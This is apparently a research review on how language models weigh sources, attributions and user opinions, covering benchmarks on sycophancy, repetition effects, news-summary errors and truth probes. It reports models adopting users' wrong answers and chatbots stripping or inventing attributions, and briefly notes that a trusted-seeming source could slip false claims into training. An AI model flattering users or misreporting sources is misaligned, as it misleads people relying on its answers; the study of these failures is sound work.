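| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Neutral mention of the false answer | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| False claim from an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
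| False claim as a bare assertion | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| False claim from Encyclopedia Britannica | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| False claim, with an instruction to trust the model's own knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| False claim, with an instruction to treat the user as authoritative | −0.49 | 0.12 |

The source shifts both models in the right direction, with the false answer stronger after Britannica than after an anonymous Reddit post. But this difference is small compared with the effect of proposing the answer at all. In Gemma, the median falls by 0.69 between the neutral mention and the bare assertion, and attributing the claim to Reddit undoes only 0.13 of this. In Llama, it undoes 0.06 of a fall of 0.28. The Reddit attribution therefore removes about a fifth of the effect in both models. Britannica adds almost nothing to a bare assertion, perhaps because the models already give an unattributed statement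 from the user about as much weight as an encyclopedia.

By the standard of the shop example, the Reddit post should hardly matter, because the models have learned who makes the car and anonymous posts are often wrong. Even the Britannica prompt is weaker evidence than it looks, because it contains only a user's statement about what Britannica says. It is more likely that the user misquoted the encyclopedia than that the encyclopedia got the maker of a well-known car wrong.

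These scores aren't probabilities and don't measure how often each model gave the false answer. A model that explains at length why Fiat is wrong may also have Fiat in its activations. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues found that the models often answered correctly even when the false answer was fairly dominant, but gave the false answer only when the true one had almost disappeared. The measure does have a causal connection with the answer. When the researchers strengthened the activations for the answer the model hadn't chosen, its final scores moved towards that answer in 67% to 85% of the factual questions, compared with 50% by chance. They counted any movement towards it as a success, even if the model's answer stayed the same.

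Llama was better than Gemma at keeping to the true answer in every condition. On KaBLE, Llama was also better at judging claims after "I believe that p", but the two models were equally good at confirming what the user believed. Reporting a belief accurately and not being swayed by it therefore seem to be partly separate skills.

### Claims the model can't check

Search assistants and similar programs often give a model documents about things that were not in its training data. The model then has no stored answer, and the source may be the only reason to prefer one claim to another.

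Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested this with 13 openly available models from the Qwen2.5, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families. The questions were about invented people, buildings, products and so on. Each prompt contained two tables about the same thing that differed in one detail, such as a person's nationality, and the model had to choose between the two values. The tables' sources were also invented, so that a real newspaper's reputation couldn't affect the choice.

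To isolate the effect of the source, the researchers asked each question with and without sources. If a model gives the first value 55% when neither table has a source, and 70% when the first table comes from a government agency and the second from a social media user, its preference for the government is 15 percentage points. They showed the tables in both orders because models tend to favour one position.

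All 13 models preferred a claim with a source to one marked as having none. Overall, they preferred claims from government agencies to those from newspapers, and claims from newspapers to those from private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 ranked both government agencies and newspapers above both kinds of individual. The models also preferred newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title had only a weak effect.

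When the values are equally plausible and there is no other information, it is reasonable to lean towards the source that is more often right. Schuster and colleagues don't claim that their ranking is correct, and they note that institutions can be captured and that an individual may know better. An invented source also has no record to check. The results therefore show that models use attributions, but not that they weight each source correctly.

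Repetition is a sharper test because the shop example shows what should happen. The researchers set one government table against a social media claim presented in three ways. They measured how much each presentation changed the models' preference, compared with a single table from one social media user.

| How the social media claim appears | Average change in preference (points) |
|---|---|
| One user's table, shown twice | 30.0 |
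| Two users, with a table each | 33.9 |
| Two users, named above one shared table | 6.2 |

Two users who make the same claim independently are better evidence than one, but a user who repeats a claim adds no evidence. All the models did nearly the reverse, siding with the user over the government when the same user's table appeared twice, but with the government when one table was attributed to two users. They responded mainly to how often a claim appeared in the prompt and only slightly to how many people had made it. They usually preferred a repeated claim with no source to an attributed one. This is a fairly clear case of leakage, because the second copy contains no new information.

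Telling the models to assess the sources and disregard "simple repetition" helped, but in most cases it didn't restore the original ranking. Further training worked better. Schuster and colleagues trained Gemma 3 4B to give the same answer whether or not the prompt repeated a table, and also asked it to consider credibility. When a government agency's claim conflicted with one that had no source, the effect of repetition fell from 45.9 points to 9.6, while the model kept 72.5% of its earlier preference for the government.

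The models had to choose one of the values without reasoning first, so preferring a value isn't the same as asserting it. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", most models rarely chose it. OLMo-2 32B gave it an average probability of 0.2%, but Qwen2.5 32B gave it 46% when the tables had sources.

### Knowing that a source is bad and ignoring it

A model could rank sources well and still repeat an unreliable one when it has no other. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, compared the two situations. They generated documents about invented government agencies, crimes and disasters in the style of various websites, and labelled each with its supposed web address. In one pair, an encyclopedia article gives an agency's budget as $11 billion, while a character in fan fiction remembers reading that it was $9.5 billion.

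In one task, the only document with the answer was unreliable, and the prompt told the model to ignore untrustworthy sources and say "I don't know" if necessary. In another, the model also had a reliable document with a slightly different figure. The table shows how often the models failed, in percent, with Encyclopedia Britannica as the reliable source.

| Model | Fan fiction alone | Fan fiction against Britannica | 4chan alone | 4chan against Britannica |
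|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 91.2 | 33.0 | 90.5 | 18.3 |
| GPT-4o | 99.8 | 24.3 | 99.5 | 10.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.3 | 6.7 | 37.3 | 2.7 |
| o4-mini | 96.7 | 2.3 | 95.8 | 1.3 |
| o3 | 99.8 | 2.8 | 99.2 | 1.3 |

OpenAI's o3 almost always chose Britannica over fan fiction, so it could evidently tell them apart. Yet when the fan fiction was the only source, it abstained on only about one question in 500. The novelist in the shop example had a ratio of 1, which means that her scene should not change what the reader believes. Most of these models instead treated a story as a weak source and relied on it when they had no other.

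The scoring may exaggerate the problem a little, because Ahdritz and Kleiman counted any failure to abstain as an error. An answer such as "The story gives a budget of $9.5 billion" would presumably count, although it attributes the figure to the story and asserts nothing about the agency. But the prompt explicitly told the models to abstain, which an ordinary user wouldn't think to do.

Models can also identify the better source and still not use that assessment in their answer. In a variant with real news articles, the researchers inserted contradictory details into pairs of articles on the same subject. In one pair, Colin Powell's shirt was yellow in one article and pink in the other. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "I don't know", while explaining that the Reuters article was more trustworthy. That was enough to favour the Reuters version, at least with a hedge.

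Schuster and colleagues found a related mismatch when they asked models directly which of two sources was more credible. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the models stated a stronger preference than they had shown when choosing between claims, and in 38 they favored the other source. Asking a model whether it trusts Reddit is therefore a poor way to predict how it will treat a claim from Reddit.

Ahdritz and Kleiman found that models which reason before answering, such as o3, were better at choosing between contradictory sources. Reasoning helped much less with abstaining, where o3 did as badly as GPT-4o. All five models are from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may have improved.

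### "I believe the answer is B" and "they believe the answer is B"

When the user is the source of a claim, a model may agree because the user's opinion is evidence or because agreeing pleases the user. Sycophancy researchers study the second possibility. Comparing how the model responds to the same opinion from the user and from someone else helps separate the two.

In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave seven small models multiple-choice exam questions from 57 subjects. Before each question, a user suggested a wrong answer, saying something like "I believe the right answer is B". The models chose the user's answer 63.7% of the time on average, with individual models ranging from 46.6% to 95.1%. With four options, a model that guessed at random would agree with the user 25% of the time, so some of this agreement is luck, especially in the weaker models.

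The researchers then varied who held the opinion. In some prompts, the user claimed to be a beginner, an intermediate or an advanced expert in the subject. Other prompts described such a person in the third person and said what "they" believe. The averages in this table come from the rates Wang and colleagues list for each model.

| Claimed expertise | Agreement with "I believe" (%) | Agreement with "they believe" (%) |
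|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 62.8 | 43.5 |
| Intermediate | 60.9 | 46.2 |
| Advanced | 62.3 | 48.1 |

Every model agreed less with the third-person version at every level of expertise. The average difference is about 16 percentage points, although Wang and colleagues give it as 13.6%. For Llama 3.1 8B, agreement with a beginner fell from 48.7% to 23.9% when "I" became "they", and its accuracy rose from 41.7% to 56.5%. Attributing an opinion to somebody else therefore reduces its influence on a model's answer but doesn't remove it.

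Wang and colleagues conclude that claimed expertise has a negligible effect. This is roughly true for users: only Pythia, one of the oldest models, agreed more with a user who claimed to be advanced than with one who claimed to be a beginner. But when the opinion came from a third person, five of the seven models gave more weight to an advanced person than to a beginner. Llama 3.1 8B agreed with 35.3% of an advanced person's wrong answers and 23.9% of a beginner's, and Qwen2.5 7B with 34.1% and 23.5%. Giving an expert more weight makes sense if opinions are treated as evidence, since an expert is more often right. By that standard, the models handled other people's opinions somewhat more sensibly than the user's, which they followed about equally often regardless of claimed expertise.

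The verb is the same in both versions, so its meaning can't explain the difference. One possible explanation is the parenthetical use of "believe". A user who says "I believe the right answer is B" just before an exam question is proposing an answer, whereas a sentence about what a professor believes can also be information about the professor. Wang and colleagues suggest instead that the models treat "I" as a direct, personal appeal and "they" as a detached report, which also fits the numbers.

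The finding that models follow a user's opinion seems to conflict with the finding that they refuse to confirm her false beliefs and tell her that she doesn't hold them. Llama 3.1 8B was tested in both kinds of experiment. When asked on KaBLE whether a user's false belief was true, it usually said no, but on exam questions it adopted almost half of the user's wrong answers. The difficulty of the questions may explain much of the difference. KaBLE's statements are mostly facts that the model can check from memory, but it often can't do the same for the exam questions. A model that is unsure has more reason to rely on the user's answer and less knowledge with which to reject it.

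Atwell and colleagues use a similar comparison to measure sycophancy. They ask a model for a probability in three versions of a prompt: with no opinion, with the opinion of an unnamed third party, and with the same opinion in the first person. If the first-person opinion moves the probability further than the third party's does, they count the extra movement as sycophancy. They report robust evidence of this extra movement in three kinds of task: predicting how a conversation will end, judging whether an action is moral, and judging whether it is culturally acceptable. In most models that already overreact to evidence, the extra movement took the stated probabilities further from those given by Bayes' rule.

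A third party's opinion is a better control than no opinion, but an imperfect one. A user may know more than an unnamed stranger, for instance about a conversation she took part in, in which case her opinion deserves extra weight. The comparison can also understate sycophancy because, as Atwell and colleagues point out, a user who mentions only one outside opinion may be hinting that she shares it.

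### Attributed claims in training text

A claim in training text can affect what the model says in every later conversation, while a claim in a prompt can affect only one. During training, a model learns to predict each word of a document from the words before it. If the document says "According to a forum post, the shop is shut", the model gets better at producing those words in that order. This procedure does not specify whether the model should answer "Yes" when someone later asks whether the shop is shut.

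*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model could learn to absorb more from a good source than from a bad one. The experiments mainly used Pythia 2.8B, which is very small by current standards. Each source was a tag of six random characters, so the model had no earlier associations with it. The tag came at the start of a short statement that an invented name, such as "xyz", stood for a famous person, such as Cleopatra.

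In the first stage of training, the model saw statements with both tags, along with questions and answers about the invented names. If the reliable tag came with "xyz Cleopatra", the answers fitted Cleopatra, such as that xyz was a queen. If the unreliable tag came with "abc Socrates", the answers didn't fit Socrates, such as that abc lived in the UK. In the second stage, the model saw statements about new names with the same two tags but no questions or answers, so the tag was the only clue to whether a statement was worth believing.

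When the researchers then asked about the new names, the model's answers agreed more often with statements from the reliable source than with those from the unreliable one, even though the model had learned both kinds equally well as text. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it was greater in larger models.

The model still learned some false information from statements tagged as unreliable. In the first stage, it did slightly worse on names with a misleading statement than on names with no statement, even though the answers in its training contradicted the misleading statements. Krasheninnikov and colleagues think this probably happened because the two names appeared next to each other, which would affect any text that mentions a false claim to attribute it to somebody.

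The model also seemed not to retain the source of a claim. The researchers trained probes on its activations as it answered questions about a name, to test whether they could identify the tag that had introduced the name. With the usual word order, the probes failed. This doesn't prove that the information is missing, but it suggests that the source affected how much the model learned without being stored itself. In that case, the model could repeat a claim but couldn't add that it came from an unreliable source.

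One result doesn't fit a simple explanation based on trust. When the researchers asked directly for the person behind a name, the model did better on new statements with a tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable tag. They had no explanation for this, but the reliable tag did produce more learning than the unfamiliar one when they combined the two stages.

### Does it help to label a document as false?

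LessWrong user gabeorosan fine-tuned models on documents containing false claims, in experiments inspired by a recent paper on "negation neglect", the tendency of models to learn a claim from text that denies it. Putting the warning "The document below is false" above every document had little effect, and the models mostly came to treat the false claims as true. Two other framings of roughly the same length reduced this significantly. One attributed the document to a known fiction author, and the other had a credible expert say that it was false.

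These are one person's informal experiments, posted as a short note without figures, so they are weak evidence about the size of the effect. They do suggest that a model can learn more from who wrote or rejected a document than from a plain statement that it is false. The author thinks this is because ordinary training text contains many signs of fiction and many experts who dispute a claim, but few documents that open by declaring everything below false. This fits with Ahdritz and Kleiman's point that developers usually train models on text without any record of where it came from, so models have to work out the kind of source mostly from the text's style.

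A qualifier inside the sentence might work better than a warning around the document, because the model can't learn the words of the claim without also processing the qualifier. In a small test of this, Krasheninnikov and colleagues replaced the random tags with "is" and "is not" and trained the model only on the resulting statements, some of which said in effect that a name was *not* Curie's. When they asked directly who the name referred to, the model had absorbed the "is" statements better than the "is not" statements. This advantage didn't appear on indirect questions, such as which country the person had lived in, so the negation had no detectable effect on what follows from the claim.

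Together with gabeorosan's finding that a plain warning had little effect, this slightly favours putting the qualifier inside the sentence. But the two sets of experiments used different claims and tests, and neither compared both positions for the same claim. Position also can't be the whole explanation, because gabeorosan's fiction author and expert qualifiers worked better than the plain warning, even though all three applied to a whole document.

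Ahdritz and Kleiman suggest training models on documents together with their web addresses, so that the models also learn the source. The experiments with tags give some reason to think this could work, but they also show a danger. In one version by Krasheninnikov and colleagues, the reliable tag marked true statements for about 95% of the names, and the unreliable tag marked false statements for about 95%. The model absorbed the reliable source's occasional false statements *more* than the unreliable source's occasional true ones, even though the answers in its training contradicted the false statements. Someone who published accurate material under one name for long enough might therefore be able to get a model to accept a few false claims.

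## Do models keep the attribution when they summarise or report?

Suppose a newspaper prints "The minister said the dam was safe", and a chatbot summarises this as "The dam was safe". The journalist reported only that the minister said this, but the summary states as fact that the dam was safe. If the dam then fails, only the summary is wrong. Even if the dam holds, readers of the summary cannot tell that the claim came from a minister, who may have had his own reasons for making it.

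A summary can also keep an attribution but change it. The examples below start from "The minister claimed that the dam was safe".

| Change to the attribution | Wording in the summary | Likely effect on the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | "The dam was safe." | She takes p as established |
| Weakened | "The dam was reportedly safe." | She knows that somebody claimed p, but can't judge the source |
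| Strengthened | "The minister confirmed that the dam was safe." | She thinks somebody has settled the matter |
| Moved | "Engineers said that the dam was safe." | She gives p the weight of an expert opinion |

Suppose the reader thinks the dam is as likely to be safe as unsafe. She expects a minister to call it safe 95% of the time if it is safe and 60% of the time if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, the minister's claim should raise her probability that the dam is safe from 50% to 61%. If the chatbot attributes the claim to engineers instead, and she expects them to call a safe dam safe just as often but an unsafe one safe only 5% of the time, her probability rises to 95%. If the chatbot drops the attribution, and she thinks it is nine times as likely to call the dam safe when it is safe as when it isn't, her probability rises to 90%. The only evidence in each case is the minister's word, so any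 increase above 61% comes from changing or dropping the attribution.

Adding an attribution can mislead too. If the dam is known to be safe, "The minister believes that the dam is safe" makes that fact sound doubtful, as does "Kim believes that Tesla designed the Tesla coil". A summary can also keep the attribution but change the claim, for example by shortening "The minister said the dam was probably safe" to "The minister said the dam was safe".

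A writer can drop some attributions without harm. If the minister mentions that the dam opened in 1962, an editor who has checked the date can print it without naming him. The attribution matters when people dispute the claim or nobody has checked it.

Simons's idea of a main point suggests one reason why a model might drop an attribution that matters. If a user asks whether the dam is safe, the main point of "The minister said the dam was safe" is that the dam is safe, and the minister is only the source. A model that shortens the text to its main point will leave out the minister, even if it handles "said" correctly elsewhere.

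### What journalists found in chatbots' answers

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public service broadcasters, examined chatbots' answers about the news. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions, such as "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?", to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Each broadcaster asked the chatbots to use its own reporting where possible. Journalists from the broadcasters rated 2,709 answers without knowing which chatbot had produced each one. They called a problem "significant" if it could materially mislead the reader or had a similarly serious effect.

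For sourcing, the journalists judged whether the chatbot's sources supported its claims. For opinion and fact, they judged whether the answer distinguished the two and attributed opinions to the right people. The table gives the percentage of answers with significant problems. The figures for quotes cover only the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quote.

| Chatbot | Sourcing (%) | Opinion and fact (%) | Direct quotes (%) |
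|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 24 | 8 | 11 |
| Copilot | 15 | 6 | 4 |
| Gemini | 72 | 6 | 20 |
| Perplexity | 15 | 6 | 11 |
| All four | 31 | 6 | 12 |

All these categories cover more than lost attribution. Sourcing problems include broken, irrelevant and missing links, and 42% of Gemini's answers had no link to a specific page. An answer could fail on sourcing even if it correctly wrote "the minister said", and it might pass without those words if it linked to the right article.

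The category for opinion and fact is closer, but it also includes opinions that the chatbot attributed to the wrong person. The 6% is a share of all answers, including answers to questions with little opinion to attribute, such as how many countries will host the 2026 World Cup. If only half the answers had contained an opinion, the rate among those would have been about 13%. The journalists also found lesser problems with opinion and fact in another 474 answers, which brings the total to 24% of all answers.

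The rate of significant problems with opinion and fact ranged from 1% to 17% across broadcasters. Differences in language and available sources may explain part of this, but so may differences in how strictly journalists applied the scale, although they all received the same instructions. A difference of one or two percentage points between chatbots is therefore weak evidence that one performs better than another.

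In two cases, Copilot repeated a claim without saying whose it was. When Radio-Canada asked how Donald Trump had calculated his tariffs, Copilot answered that the United States was imposing tariffs equivalent to those of its trading partners. This was the White House's explanation, which several economists had rejected, but Copilot presented it as fact. For Czech Radio, it took a politician's praise of NATO from an interview and stated without attribution that NATO membership provides the best security guarantees in modern history.

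ChatGPT attributed the words "balanced and fair", describing a minerals deal, to President Zelensky, although its source attributed them to Ukraine's economy minister, Yulia Svyrydenko. AI assistants also misattributed claims to the broadcasters that had reported them. Copilot credited the German broadcaster ZDF with a view about climate change and the Los Angeles fires that came from Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London. Gemini named the Swedish broadcaster SVT as one of Orbán's critics. A reader of that answer may give the criticism more weight because it seems to come from a broadcaster, and may also conclude that SVT takes sides. In a BBC survey, 42% of UK adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors.

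Perplexity attributed a claim to the Georgian broadcaster that the broadcaster had not made. It found nothing on the broadcaster's website about Elon Musk giving a Nazi salute, and answered that, according to the broadcaster, he had not given one. In another answer about Musk, Gemini attributed a claim to a Wikipedia page but left out that the page itself attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and cited an article in *Le Monde*.

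A model can also keep the attribution but leave out how uncertain the claim was. Gemini wrote that the United States Geological Survey had estimated deaths from the Myanmar earthquake could exceed 10,000. The Spanish broadcaster RTVE said Gemini should have written that the survey's model gave a 35% probability of 10,000 to 100,000 deaths.

Gemini scored high for sourcing problems partly because it added unsupported attributions. In 54% of its answers, the journalists found phrases such as "according to RTVE and other sources" with a link to a different source or no link. No other chatbot did this in more than 4% of its answers. The EBU and BBC suspect that Gemini did this because it was asked to use a particular broadcaster's reporting. Ordinary users rarely ask for that, so the 54% may not apply to them. Because a model can add unsupported attributions, counting phrases like "according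 to" would be a poor way to measure whether it keeps the original ones.

### Have chatbots improved?

The BBC had run a similar test on its own in December 2024, so it could compare its results. The share of answers with problems separating opinion from fact fell from 12% to 3%. This is encouraging, but the second figure is based on 237 answers, so about seven had such problems. The first test also used paid versions of some chatbots, and the second had fewer questions about fast-moving stories.

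Developers have since replaced the models behind these chatbots. When the EBU called for stricter accountability for AI companies in July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 2025 results. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has begun a separate series of tests, putting the same questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that the models were inconsistent in how openly they attributed claims to sources. Full Fact scored attribution under "transparency", along with communicating uncertainty and separating fact from opinion, so this category too covers more than lost attribution. It also found that several models stated rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

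### When a summary widens a scientific finding

Summaries of scientific papers often leave out the limits on a finding. Suppose a paper contains the sentence "In this trial, the drug reduced heart attacks among men over 60". If a summary shortens this to "The drug reduces heart attacks", it leaves out the trial and the patients' sex and age, and it turns a past result into a general rule. Linguists call the shortened sentence a generic, which is a claim about a whole category without specifying how many members it covers.

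*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) measured how often language models overgeneralise findings when they summarise research. Ten models, including versions of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Claude and LLaMA, were given abstracts and articles, and almost 5,000 of their summaries were analysed. Utrecht University's *Most leading chatbots routinely exaggerate science findings* gives the rate of inaccurate conclusions as up to 73%, a maximum, not an average across the models.

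The researchers also compared the models' summaries with summaries that people had written of the same articles. The odds ratio for broad generalisations was 4.85, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.06 to 7.70. Peters and Chin-Yee describe this as "nearly five times more likely", but an odds ratio of 4.85 isn't a fivefold increase in probability unless the generalisations are rare. For example, if people overgeneralised in 20% of their summaries, their odds would be 0.25. Then

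$$0.25 \times 4.85 \approx 1.21, \qquad \frac{1.21}{1 + 1.21} \approx 55\%$$

The models would overgeneralise in 55% of their summaries, a little under three times as often as the human writers. That is still a large difference and, given the interval, it is unlikely to be due to chance. But PsyPost points out that the human summaries were written by or for experts, so writers addressing the general public might have done worse. The texts were also largely medical.

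These rates measure changes to p, whereas a lost attribution is a change to the words around it. A model could be good at preserving p and bad at keeping the attribution, or the reverse. For example, "The researchers found that the drug reduces heart attacks" names the right source but overstates the finding. A summary that says "The drug reduced heart attacks among men over 60 in one trial" keeps every limit on the finding but omits the researchers.

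Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025) observe in *Generics in science communication* that scientists often write generics themselves, but warn that these sentences can lead to overgeneralisation, especially when different audiences interpret them differently. A model that copies a generic into its summary may therefore report its source faithfully and still give a lay reader a stronger belief than the scientists intended.

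### Counting the attributions that disappear

To measure lost attribution directly, a researcher could mark every attributed claim in a document, find those that the summary repeats, and calculate

$$\text{loss rate} = \frac{\text{repeated claims without their attribution}}{\text{all attributed claims that the summary repeats}}$$

If an article contains ten attributed claims and the summary repeats four of them, one without its source, the loss rate is 25%. The six omitted claims don't count, because readers can't mistake a claim for fact if they never see it. The journalists in the EBU and BBC study rated whole answers, so they would have recorded at most one problem with separating opinion from fact in this summary, however many attributions it dropped.

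The same calculation would work for medical and legal documents, where the attribution often matters more than in news. If a summary shortens "The patient reports that he has stopped drinking" to "The patient has stopped drinking", the next doctor may assume that somebody has already checked, when she may need to check herself. Similarly, a summary of a court filing might omit "the plaintiff alleges that" from "The plaintiff alleges that the company knew the valve was faulty". Because "know" is factive, the summary's writer is then committed to the fault as well as to the company's knowledge of it, and these may be what the court has to decide.

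### Asking for accuracy, and other remedies

Asking models to be accurate made the scientific summaries worse. Peters told Healthcare in Europe that people may expect a more reliable summary if they ask ChatGPT to avoid inaccuracies, and that the findings "prove the opposite". It isn't clear why, but one possible reason is that "accurate" is ambiguous. A summary of the minister's statement can be accurate about what he said or about the dam. A model that applies the instruction to the dam may replace a cautious report with a confident statement of what it treats as true. Similarly, Nguyen and Salim found that instructing models to check the facts made them less likely to confirm what the user believed.

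Instructing a model to keep each claim's source and the writer's hedges would avoid this ambiguity. In an article for Stuff (2025), the researchers suggest that developers build in prompts that encourage more cautious language about research. But caution alone could damage an attribution too, because a model that adds "reportedly" to every sentence would weaken well-supported claims along with doubtful ones.

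The researchers also recommend models like Claude, the most accurate in their study, although developers have released many models since. Newer models in the study tended to generalise more than older ones, so readers can't assume that a later version will be better. The researchers suggest lowering a model's temperature too, a setting that controls how much chance affects its choice of words. This might reduce occasional lapses, but it wouldn't correct a model whose most probable wording already leaves out the limits.

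For news, the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) sets out standards that developers could train or test their models against. Under these standards, a chatbot should attribute opinions clearly and accurately, and convey how certain a statement is. The toolkit also has separate entries for failing to signal an opinion, attributing an opinion to the wrong person, attributing a quote to the wrong speaker and overstating the scope of a claim. A developer who changed a prompt could use these entries to check whether the model now preserved more attributions or only added more links.

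## Can a model's activations show both who believes a claim and whether it is true?

When a model's summary says a dam is safe but omits that this was a minister's claim, the model may have lost track of who made the claim, or it may have kept that information and left it out of the text. A researcher can check by training one probe to predict the minister's view from the model's activations and another to predict whether the dam is safe.

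### How to train a linear probe

A model's activations for one token at one layer are a list of numbers, often several thousand long. To find out whether these numbers show that a statement is true, a researcher collects statements whose truth she knows, such as "The city of Paris is in France". She runs the model on each one and saves the numbers for the final token, by which point the model has processed the whole statement. She then fits the probe to them, usually by logistic regression:

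$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w \cdot x + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the list of activations, $w$ contains one weight for each number in it, $b$ is a constant, and $\hat{y}$ is the estimated probability that the statement is true. Training chooses the $w$ and $b$ that minimise

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[\,y_i \log \hat{y}_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-\hat{y}_i)\,\big]$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if statement $i$ is true and 0 if it is false. Confident mistakes cost the most. The language model itself doesn't change. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, which researchers call a truth direction if it separates true statements from false ones. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), the researchers train such probes on 70% of each dataset and test them on the other 30%. An even simpler method, which Marks and Tegmark used in 2023, takes the direction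 from the average activation of the false statements to the average activation of the true ones.

A probe is trained only to match labels, so it may learn any property that correlates with truth in the training statements. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) describes a way to check for this, which is to train a second classifier on the words of the statements alone. On most of Marks and Tegmark's datasets, this classifier's accuracy is close to 50%, which is chance. On one set of negated statements, it scores 50% while probes on two Llama 2 models reach 96% and 99%. But in the smaller model, a probe trained on "larger than" comparisons scored only 7% on "smaller than" comparisons, so it had not learned truth. It had presumably learned something like the order of the two numbers, which gives the opposite answer when "smaller" replaces "larger".

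### Four readings of one probe

Suppose a probe outputs "true" for "Alice believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia". The probe may be detecting that the claim about Canberra is true, or that the whole sentence is true because Alice does believe the claim. It may also be detecting that Alice holds this belief, or that the claim is likely to appear in this text because the model assigns a high probability to "Canberra" there.

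The second and third readings give the same answer for "believes" but not for "doubts". "Alice doubts that Sydney is the capital" can be true as a whole even though Alice doesn't believe that Sydney is the capital. Likelihood also differs from truth, since a model may assign a high probability to a common mistake in a sentence about what people believe. To study likelihood separately, Marks and Tegmark made a dataset called "likely". *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) explains that the dataset's labels show whether a word is a likely continuation of a text that makes no factual claim.

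In ordinary text, it is hard to completely separate who believes a claim from whether it is true. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) examines news articles in which annotators had labelled every event in the style of FactBank. They marked about 2.1% of the events as certainly false. If false events were scattered at random, two events from the same article would both be false about 0.044% of the time, but the actual figure was about twice that, at 0.09%. After one false claim in a document, a model can therefore predict the rest slightly better by expecting more false claims. Training a model to predict text thus gives it some pressure to represent truth, but it may learn something closer to "true by the standards of this document".

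### A probe that is right 90% of the time

Suppose a researcher has 100 sentences about Alice, who believes most of the true claims in them and doubts most of the false ones.

| | "Alice believes that p" | "Alice doubts that p" |
|---|---|---|
| **p is true** | 45 | 5 |
| **p is false** | 5 | 45 |

A probe that detects only Alice's opinion outputs "true" for the 50 sentences with "believes" and "false" for the 50 with "doubts". It is right 45 times in each column, so it scores 90% as a truth probe even though it contains no information about Australia or any other topic. A classifier given only the words would also score 90%, by checking for "believes".

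The ten sentences in which Alice is wrong expose the problem. The opinion probe gets all ten wrong, whereas a probe that reads truth and makes random mistakes 10% of the time would get about nine right. More generally, if Alice is right in a share $a$ of the sentences,

$$\text{accuracy} = a \times \text{accuracy when Alice is right} + (1-a) \times \text{accuracy when she is wrong}$$

With $a = 0.9$, the second term can add at most 10 points, so the overall score depends little on the sentences that matter. Training on such a set is also risky, because the procedure may learn to detect Alice's opinion instead of the truth if the activations show her opinion more clearly.

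The remedy is to use equal numbers of sentences for every combination of verb and truth value of p. In the set below, suppose the text before each sentence establishes that Alice accepts p when the verb is "believes" or "knows" and rejects p when it is "doubts".

| Sentence | Is p true? | Is the whole sentence true? | Does Alice hold p? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice believes that Canberra is the capital | Yes | Yes | Yes |
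| Alice believes that Sydney is the capital | No | Yes | Yes |
| Alice doubts that Canberra is the capital | Yes | Yes | No |
| Alice doubts that Sydney is the capital | No | Yes | No |
| Alice knows that Canberra is the capital | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Alice knows that Sydney is the capital | No | No | Yes |

If probes are scored on whether p is true, a probe that reads the truth of p gets 100%, one that reads the truth of the whole sentence gets 67% (four rows out of six), and one that reads Alice's opinion gets 50%. The sentences with "knows" are necessary because "know" is factive. Without them, the whole sentence would be true in every row, and nobody could tell whether a probe was reading the truth of the whole sentence.

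This set doesn't control for likelihood. To do that, the researcher would measure the probability the model assigns to each claim after each attribution, then choose claims so that the true and false ones are equally probable on average. She could then train a probe on plain assertions, such as "Canberra is the capital", and test whether it still separates true claims from false ones after each verb.

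### When the probe finds Alice's opinion

Researchers would like to read what a model has learned even when people don't know the answer, and for that they need methods that work without labels. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, tested several. The best known is contrast-consistent search, or CCS, which Burns and colleagues had introduced shortly before. It takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and makes two texts from it, $x^+$ ending in "Yes" and $x^-$ ending in "No". It then looks for a probe $p$ that minimises

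$$\big[p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term is small when the probabilities of the two answers add up to 1. The second is small when at least one of them is close to 0, so a probe can't do well by giving every answer 50%. The idea was that few properties besides truth would behave this way.

Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe can meet both conditions perfectly by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could give "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 whenever Alice would say yes, and the reverse whenever she would say no. The first term is then $[1-(1-0)]^2 = 0$ and the second is $\min\{1,0\}^2 = 0$, however often Alice is wrong.

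They also tested this in practice by giving Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, film reviews to classify as positive or negative. Before the final answer, they inserted either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random. The prompts therefore paired each opinion with both correct answers, as in the table above. On these prompts, CCS and two other methods that don't use labels predicted what Alice thought and failed to predict whether the review was positive. When the researchers instead ended each prompt with "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, and many of the CCS probes identified the added word perfectly.

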